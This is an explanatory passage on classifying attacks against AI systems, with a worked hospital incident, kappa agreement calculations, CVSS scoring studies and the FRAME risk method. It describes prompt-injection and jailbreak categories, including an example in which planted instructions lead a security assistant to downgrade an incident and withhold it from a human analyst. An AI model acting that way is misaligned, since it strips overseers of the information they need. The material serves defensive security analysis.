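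Security testers face a related problem when they decide whether a test attack has succeeded. They traditionally look for a compromised resource, such as a stolen password or a server under their control. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this misses failures in how a system behaves. In their example, an assistant helps a company's security team sort alerts, and a tester plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident and doesn't pass it to a human analyst, although the tester hasn't stolen anything or broken into any system.

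Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting a test as successful when an attacker could realistically make the system violate an *operational objective*, an outcome or limit that the system is there to preserve. An objective can be a strict rule, such as never taking a destructive action without human approval, or a minimum level of accuracy. They don't count every mistake as a successful attack. The tester has to state what the attacker can do, show how the attacker influenced the system, and identify the objective violated. Because a model may respond differently each time, the evidence may be a success rate over many attempts.

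The asset-by-property grid already covers much of this because it lists the working assistant as an asset. The downgraded alert would go in the assistant's integrity cell. OWASP handles the problem similarly by defining "modification" to include manipulating a model's behaviour.

The argument gives operators a reason to write down their objectives, because nobody can check whether a chatbot behaved as intended until its operator has said what was intended. The hospital might write that the chatbot must never give a dose without quoting a guideline and must not help anybody harm a patient.

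There is some evidence that the wording of the objective matters. In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 attacks on 11 language models and used automated judges to decide which answers were harmful. When they had the same answers judged again, the measured success rate depended on how they described the forbidden behaviour to the judge. Two testers without a written objective could easily count the same answer differently.

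Classifying attacks by the objectives they violate still requires a misuse category. The objectives belong to whoever runs the system, and a criminal who runs an altered model at home has no objective that the model violates.

### How published schemes record overlaps

The NIST index has 36 entries but only 23 identifiers, because some attacks appear more than once. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can use the same technique for different goals. However, they don't handle the repeats consistently:

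| Attack | Identifier | Where the index lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity and privacy |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 | Availability |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain attacks |

If a company's incident log contains only the code NISTAML.018, a reader knows the technique but can't tell whether the attacker wanted private data or a slower service. NISTAML.026 identifies both the technique and the kind of loss, while NISTAML.051 identifies the technique and the attacker's route but not the loss.

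The numbers can also cause software to misclassify attacks. The first two digits after the dot match a goal, and 01 stands for availability. Prompt injection numbers start with 01, so a program that grouped incidents by those digits would count every prompt injection as an attack on availability. But the section on prompt injection gives misuse, privacy and integrity as examples of what the attacker might want.

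This matters because the index is partly meant for software. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said it would help companies build products that check compliance. On the document's web page, NIST also reports an error on one of the index's two pages, which it may correct in a later edition. A company can avoid most of these problems by storing the identifier and the attacker's goal in separate fields.

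Truong-Le and colleagues give each attack exactly one main class and record the attacker's objective, the impact and other details separately. They choose the class by the attack's "decisive causal mechanism", the part that makes it work. For example, they class hiding instructions in a tool's description as an attack on tools, even though the agent follows planted text as it would in a prompt injection. Each attack is counted once, so the totals for the eight classes add up to the 284 attacks in the review.

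They also wrote rules for deciding what counts as one attack. An attack that causes several kinds of harm or passes through several stages still counts as one. But two attacks that use the same malicious file count separately if one relies on the agent obeying the file's text and the other on a computer running its code.

Deciding which attacks to list seems to be harder than choosing their class. Two people listed the attacks independently and found 367 between them, but only 164 appeared on both lists. Both people classified 159 of these, and they chose the same class for 79% of them. Their kappa score was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

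The main class in this scheme describes the mechanism of an attack, which is a weakness for readers who want to know who was hurt. Two attacks on tools might have different victims, and a reader would have to look in the other fields to find out. Some classes, such as attacks on coding agents, also seem to describe a setting more than a mechanism.

Hong and colleagues take the opposite approach in their review of 272 studies, first published in October 2025 and since updated. They give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. For example, a jailbreak might use one language model to write its prompts and also spread the request over several messages. A reader looking for either feature would find it. Because a method can have several labels, adding up the categories counts some methods more than once.

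An asset-based record can combine the two approaches. It lists one primary loss for each incident, so that managers can count incidents, and any secondary losses, so that readers can see who else was harmed.

### Labelling a compound incident at the hospital

The record needs four fields:

1. *Primary loss:* the loss that would hurt people most if nobody dealt with it today.
2. *Secondary losses:* every other loss, with the asset and the people who suffer.
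3. *Route:* how the attacker got in at each stage, including any steps that harmed nobody.
4. *Order of steps:* what happened when, and which steps made others possible.

Suppose an attacker uses a data scientist's stolen password to copy the classifier's file. The classifier is small, and the attacker reconstructs twelve recognisable training scans from its weights, two of which have a patient's name printed in the corner. The attacker also uses the weights to design faint noise, which an accomplice at a partner clinic adds to three healthy patients' scans before sending them to the hospital. The classifier classifies all three scans as diseased, and the clinic bills the patients' insurers for treatment.

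The hospital learns about this in reverse. On day 47 a doctor notices that one patient's follow-up scan doesn't match the earlier reading. On day 50 the hospital's engineers find the copying in their logs. On day 53 the reconstructed scans appear on a website. By then the record should look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary loss | Integrity: the classifier reported disease in three healthy patients, and one has started treatment |
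| Secondary losses | Privacy: strangers have twelve past patients' scans, two of them with names. Intellectual property: the hospital no longer has sole control of its classifier |
| Route | A stolen password; the attacker's own computer; the clinic's link for sending scans |
| Order of steps | Day 1: copying. Day 15: reconstruction. Days 40 to 46: altered scans. The copying made both later steps possible |

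The misread scans come first because a healthy patient is being treated and the hospital can stop that today, but it can't get the stolen file back. The primary loss can change as the hospital learns more. If the engineers had found the copying on day 2, they would probably have put privacy first, since the weights might already have exposed patients' data.

A single label would serve one reader of the record at the expense of the others:

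| Label | What the lawyer would miss | What the privacy officer would miss | What the clinician would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Nothing about the theft, but the insurance fraud | That the stolen file contained patients' data | That any reading was wrong |
| Patient data breach | The hospital's claim against the thief for copying its classifier | That three current patients have false results on file | That any reading was wrong |
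| Misread scans | That anybody stole the classifier | The twelve past patients | That the attacker can produce more altered scans |

The privacy officer has the tightest deadline. If the weights count as personal data, the hospital became aware of a breach on day 50, and the 72 hours run out on day 53. A hospital that had assumed its classifier was anonymous might start counting only when the scans appeared online, after the deadline had passed. The altered scans may also need reporting, because they put false information into three patients' records.

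The clinician needs to know the order of the attacker's steps to decide which scans to recheck. The attacker had the weights from day 1, so every scan the clinic sent after that date is suspect, including those from before day 40. Correcting the three known readings would not end the danger, because noise designed on the stolen file will keep working until the hospital replaces the classifier, and it might also fool a replacement trained on the same scans.

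The sequence shows the engineers three places where the hospital could have interrupted the attack. A second check at login might have stopped the copying. Training with differential privacy would have made the reconstruction much harder. Comparing each scan with the original on the clinic's scanner would have exposed the noise.

In its annual figures, the hospital should report one incident and three losses. If it counted only the primary loss from each incident, it would report no privacy breach for the year, even though strangers had seen twelve patients' scans. Reporting the losses without the number of incidents would make it look as if there had been three attackers.

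NIST classifies the reconstruction as NISTAML.032 and the altered scans as NISTAML.022. The theft has no NIST identifier because the attacker used a stolen password instead of queries.

If the doctors stop using the classifier while the hospital trains a new one, the record also needs an availability entry, which would put the incident in all four categories.

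## Testing whether the taxonomy works

A classic test of a taxonomy is that nothing should fit two categories at once, so this one fails if an incident belongs in all four. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists that test and five others, all taken from the security researcher Edward Amoroso. Howard and Longstaff used the list to design a scheme for the CERT Coordination Center, which had been collecting reports of internet attacks since 1989.

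| Test | What it requires | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | No attack fits two categories | Label 50 old incidents and count those with two labels |
| Exhaustive | Every attack fits some category | Try attacks from a source that the designers did not use |
| Unambiguous | The definitions leave no doubt about where an attack goes | Ask people to mark every case they had to guess |
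| Repeatable | Anybody who classifies the attack gets the same result | Have two people label the same attacks separately |
| Accepted | People find the categories logical enough to adopt | See which labels staff use when nobody makes them |
| Useful | The categories teach people something | Find a decision that a label changed |

Howard and Longstaff expected every taxonomy to fall short somewhere, because a taxonomy only approximates reality. They had the most trouble with exclusivity, because real attackers combine methods and the standard terms overlap. For example, a virus can contain a logic bomb (code that does its damage when some condition is met).

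A scheme that lets an attack have several labels deliberately gives up exclusivity. Trusted Introducer, a European service for computer security incident response teams, likewise describes its *Incident Classification Taxonomy* as "not an exclusive taxonomy". The hospital can still make categories exclusive for losses by giving each loss exactly one category, even when an attack causes several losses.

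Howard and Longstaff also argued that sorting attacks only by result, such as corruption, leakage and denial, gives limited insight because the list is so short. That is a fair criticism of the four categories if people record only the label, so it is a good reason to record the asset and the route as well.

They also identified two kinds of intruder who don't fit a short list of results. One gains extra access and does nothing with it, which the hospital can record as a step that has caused no loss yet. The other uses the victim's computers without slowing anyone down. For example, somebody might use the hospital's account with a model supplier to write advertising. The doctors still get their answers and no secrets get out, but the hospital pays the bill. None of the four definitions clearly covers this. The hospital could file it under availability, like other attacks on paid-for usage,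 but it has to write that decision down so that the next person files such cases the same way.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Repeatability is the easiest of the six to put a number on. Suppose two people each label the same 100 attacks by primary loss, without talking to each other:

| Rater A ↓ / Rater B → | Intellectual property | Privacy | Integrity | Availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
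| Intellectual property | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Privacy | 6 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Integrity | 0 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 35 |
| Availability | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

They chose the same label 78 times (the diagonal), but some of those matches would have happened by luck. If both had handed out labels at random in these proportions, both would have picked intellectual property for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the attacks. Adding up the four categories gives the agreement to expect by chance:

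0.20² + 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.275

*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

κ = (0.78 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) ≈ 0.70

Scores from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly described as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. With only 100 attacks, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so a change from 0.70 to 0.75 after a rewrite would be little evidence of improvement.

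Of the 22 disagreements, 12 are between intellectual property and privacy. If the hospital merged those two into one confidentiality category, the raters would match on 90 attacks. Chance agreement would rise as well, because one category would now hold half of the attacks:

0.50² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395

κ = (0.90 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) ≈ 0.83

The merged scheme looks better but gives the hospital less information. Fifty attacks would carry the same label, so the privacy officer, who may have 72 hours to report a breach, would have to review each one again to find those that exposed patient data. Merging every category into one would produce perfect agreement, but the labels would no longer distinguish one attack from another.

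Reading the 12 cases first makes more sense. Perhaps in eight of them a thief copied a model trained on patients' records, and the definitions did not specify which loss takes priority. A written rule that settled those eight would raise the matches to 86 and kappa to about 0.81, if the totals stayed the same. The hospital would get most of the improvement and keep the distinction.

Some of the 12 disagreements may not be real, because both raters might have recorded the theft and the exposure but in a different order. A scheme with several labels therefore needs one kappa for the primary loss and one for each category, based on whether each rater said the attack caused that kind of loss.

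Kappa also depends on the mix of attacks in the sample. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, collected attacks from published papers, and over 80% of their records were attacks on integrity, while 4% were attacks on availability. If the hospital drew its test sample from the literature, it might get 82% integrity, 4% availability and 7% each for the other two. Raters who agreed on 90% of those attacks would have a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the same agreement on the balanced sample above. The hospital would do better to pick similar numbers of attacks from each category, and to use the same sample whenever it compares two versions of its scheme.

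### Where people disagree in practice

The largest recent test of this kind is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract descriptions of attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. They covered only attacks on language models already in use, so they left out poisoning. They placed every type in a matrix with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique.

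| Target | Attack types | Closest category here |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the model's safety training | 377 | Misuse |
| Hijacking a system or its tools | 68 | Integrity |
| Extracting information | 35 | Intellectual property and privacy together |
| Disrupting the service | 27 | Availability |

One rule for doubtful cases separates the first two targets. An attack bypasses safety training if it succeeds as soon as the model *writes* something harmful, such as the source code of a virus. It is a hijacking if it succeeds only when the model *does* something, such as running that code. The distinction matters in practice because a filter on the model's text can stop the first kind of attack, whereas the second calls for limits on what the model can access.

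The other rule assigns an attack to a column according to which defence, if it worked perfectly, would stop the attack. For example, a harmful request written in code goes under obfuscation because a model that recognised every disguised request would refuse it.

Two experts labelled 115 of the attacks. They agreed on which of the 24 cells an attack belonged in 86.1% of the time (kappa 0.84), and on which of the 507 types it was 70.4% of the time (kappa 0.70). For the types, kappa is about the same as the percentage agreement because two people choosing among 507 labels rarely match by chance. The experts started from labels suggested by the language model, which probably raised their agreement.

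The experts disagreed about cells most often on information disclosure (6 of the 15 attacks sampled) and service disruption (4 of 15). In one case they had to decide whether extracting the documents that a chatbot retrieves was a hijacking or a theft of information. After they discussed the disputed cases using the rules, agreement on cells rose to 89.6%.

The rules leave fewer attacks in doubt, but some remain. Iyer and colleagues also had a second language model sort 200 of the attacks again. It moved 11 of them to a different target, and 6 of those were on the border between bypassing safety training and hijacking, where the first rule applies.

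Incident reports raise a different problem, because the person filling one in has to judge the harm as well as the attack. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve industry experts and then proposed, in *Position*, a standard form for reporting AI security incidents. It has more than 25 questions, with separate fields for the asset the attacker targeted, the type of attack, the security property affected and the resulting harm. A reporter who is unsure about one of these can therefore still fill in the others.

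Three of the researchers tried a draft of the form on incidents from existing databases. They agreed on most fields but disagreed about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an incident could happen to other systems. They did not report a kappa. They had also helped design the form, so they probably found it easier to use than strangers would.

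MITRE started its own scheme for sharing AI incidents at about the same time as the proposal and asks for less detail. Bieringer and colleagues admit that 25 questions may be too many and that their form does not handle AI agents or systems made of several models. The second problem has become more serious as companies have started using agents.

### What the standard vulnerability score shows

Specialists in ordinary computer security have tried for two decades to get people to score confidentiality, integrity and availability consistently. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer chooses a value for each of eight *metrics*. Three are the flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. The other five describe how an attacker would exploit the flaw.

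Two studies compared the severity scores people gave to flaws with those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. In a survey by Holm and Afridi, 38% of ratings put the flaw in a different severity band from the database's. Allodi and colleagues found that computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but that the more knowledgeable groups' scores also varied widely.

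Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. Their answers varied even on basic facts. For a flaw in Google Chrome that a victim triggers by visiting a web page, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a victim triggers by opening a document, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. The official guidance gives network for the first and local for the second, but 30% of participants had never read it.

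Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity than before. Each participant rated four flaws, so if a single change counted, a change in about one rating in four would be enough to produce that figure. Even so, the hospital should compare each rater's labels with their own earlier ones as well as with a colleague's.

Wunder and colleagues did not test confidentiality, integrity and availability, because those ratings depend too much on how an organisation uses the software. In the comments, people complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate these three, compared with 18 times for the metric with the next most complaints. One person could not tell which data the flaw put at risk.

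Raters can disagree under any taxonomy based on harm, because attack descriptions often omit whose data was in the model, and two careful people will guess differently. The hospital can reduce the problem by giving its raters the asset list, with owners and likely victims, before they start.

The evidence on whether experience improves scoring is mixed. Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with years of work. Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with badly defined metrics than with who did the scoring, so rewriting a definition is probably a better first step than looking for better raters. A scheme can still be useful when its ratings are not fully consistent. Among Wunder and colleagues' participants, 85% thought CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

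### Looking for attacks that fit nowhere

Iyer and colleagues checked their list of types against papers they had not used to build it, to see whether it was exhaustive. An independent survey cited 26 relevant papers on attacks, 18 of which were not in their collection. Every technique in those 18 already had a place in the taxonomy. The hospital could run the same test with a year of published attacks that its taxonomy's designers have not seen.

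A scheme can pass this test just by being vague. Sixty of the 507 types are catch-alls that each hold ten or more different techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. Of the 2,521 attacks the language model extracted, 161 fitted no type. The researchers reviewed these by hand and dropped them, mostly because they were not attacks on language models in use, but about eight were borderline.

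The matrix also lacks an attack type for stealing information through instructions planted in material that a model reads, although two public benchmarks (standard sets of tests), InjecAgent and AgentDojo, include such attacks. This is probably because each type could go in only one cell, and nearly all the planted-instruction attacks went under hijacking. Someone using the matrix to look for data theft would miss this kind of attack. If types could have several labels, it could appear under both hijacking and data theft.

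Once every attack has a place in a matrix, researchers can see which kinds nobody is testing. Iyer and colleagues compared the matrix with HarmBench, which tests whether attackers can get harmful text out of a model, and the two benchmarks with planted instructions. Together these cover 6 of the 24 cells, and three more benchmarks covered no additional cells. No benchmark tests attacks that disrupt the service, although one published attack cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute.

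The benchmarks score only the content of a model's answers, so if someone added an attack that made the answers slow but left them correct, it would count as a failed attack. To detect it, a benchmark would also have to measure length, delay and cost.

Coverage depends on whether people count cells or attack types. By attack type it is about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the areas that researchers study most. The hospital should count cells too, by marking on its asset-by-property grid which losses its own security tests could detect. If every mark is in the integrity column, its next tests should cover the other columns.

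### Checking whether the categories change a decision

FRAME, the method by Shapira and colleagues, is a good test of usefulness, because it turns categories into a ranked list of risks. Bitton and colleagues, at the same university, had earlier scored the severity of attacks by asking security experts to rank their attributes. FRAME relies more on published results. The owner of a system answers a questionnaire, which includes a question on how bad each of 11 impacts would be:

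| Category in FRAME | Impacts |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Revealing who was in the training data; inferring general facts about the data; reconstructing the data; copying the model |
| Integrity | Wrong answers to chosen inputs; a backdoor; wrong answers for one group of inputs |
| Availability | Slower answers to everything; slower answers to certain inputs; costlier training; wrong answers to everything |

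Model copying falls under privacy, as in the NIST taxonomy. It has its own question, so a designer can move it to intellectual property without changing anything else.

FRAME estimates the likelihood of each attack from the owner's answers and from success rates in published papers, and multiplies:

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact (at most 10)

An attack with several impacts gets a combined score. If the severities are s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1, the combined impact is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). (The paper's printed formula lacks the first "1 −", which would give worse attacks lower scores. The text describes the opposite, so this is presumably a slip.)

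For an online shop's model that ranks customer reviews, the greatest risk was a fake review written to rank highly, with a risk score of 5.98. A second version of that attack came next, followed by attacks that slow the model down, at 2.85. Copying the model scored 2.68. The researchers calculated that if the shop trained the model on such fake reviews to make it more resistant, the top score would fall from 5.98 to 1.80 and slowdown attacks would move to the top of the list. A company that called all of these "adversarial attacks" might have thought the extra training had dealt with them.

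The owners of the six systems in the study agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated their overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. But they all saw FRAME's ranking before giving an opinion, and approving a sensible list is easier than producing the same one independently. A stronger test would have the owners rank the risks before seeing FRAME's ranking.

How a designer divides the categories can also affect the scores. Suppose an attack has a likelihood of 0.4 and one impact with a severity of 0.5, so its risk is 2. If the designer splits that impact into two, each with a severity of 0.5, the combined impact becomes 0.75 and the risk rises to 3, although the attack is the same. Anyone who feeds a taxonomy into a formula should merge a few entries and check whether the highest-ranked attacks change.

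### Warning signs and when to revise

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" grows from one review to the next | A new kind of attack, or a definition that people don't understand | Read every entry; add a rule, or a category if the entries share a kind of loss |
| One label covers nearly everything | The category is too broad, or staff use it as a default | Relabel a sample, then consider splitting it |
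| Disagreements gather on one pair of categories | The definitions overlap | Write a rule for the border, with an example |
| The same person changes their mind months later | The record lacks a fact that the label depends on | Add a field for that fact |
| A category stays empty for a year | No attacks, or no means of noticing them | Check the means of noticing before deleting the category |
| Two labels always lead to the same action | The distinction isn't useful | Merge them |

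The hospital should review the scheme once a year, or sooner if an incident fits no category, if the law changes what the hospital has to report, or if the hospital adds an asset, for example by letting the chatbot book appointments.

It helps to keep a fixed set of about 50 attacks with agreed labels and the reasons for them. After each revision, two people who did not write the new rules label the set again, and the hospital compares the new kappa with the previous one. Each label in the incident log also needs the scheme's version number. Otherwise, a manager who sees privacy incidents double in a year can't tell whether attackers' behavior has changed or only the definition has.
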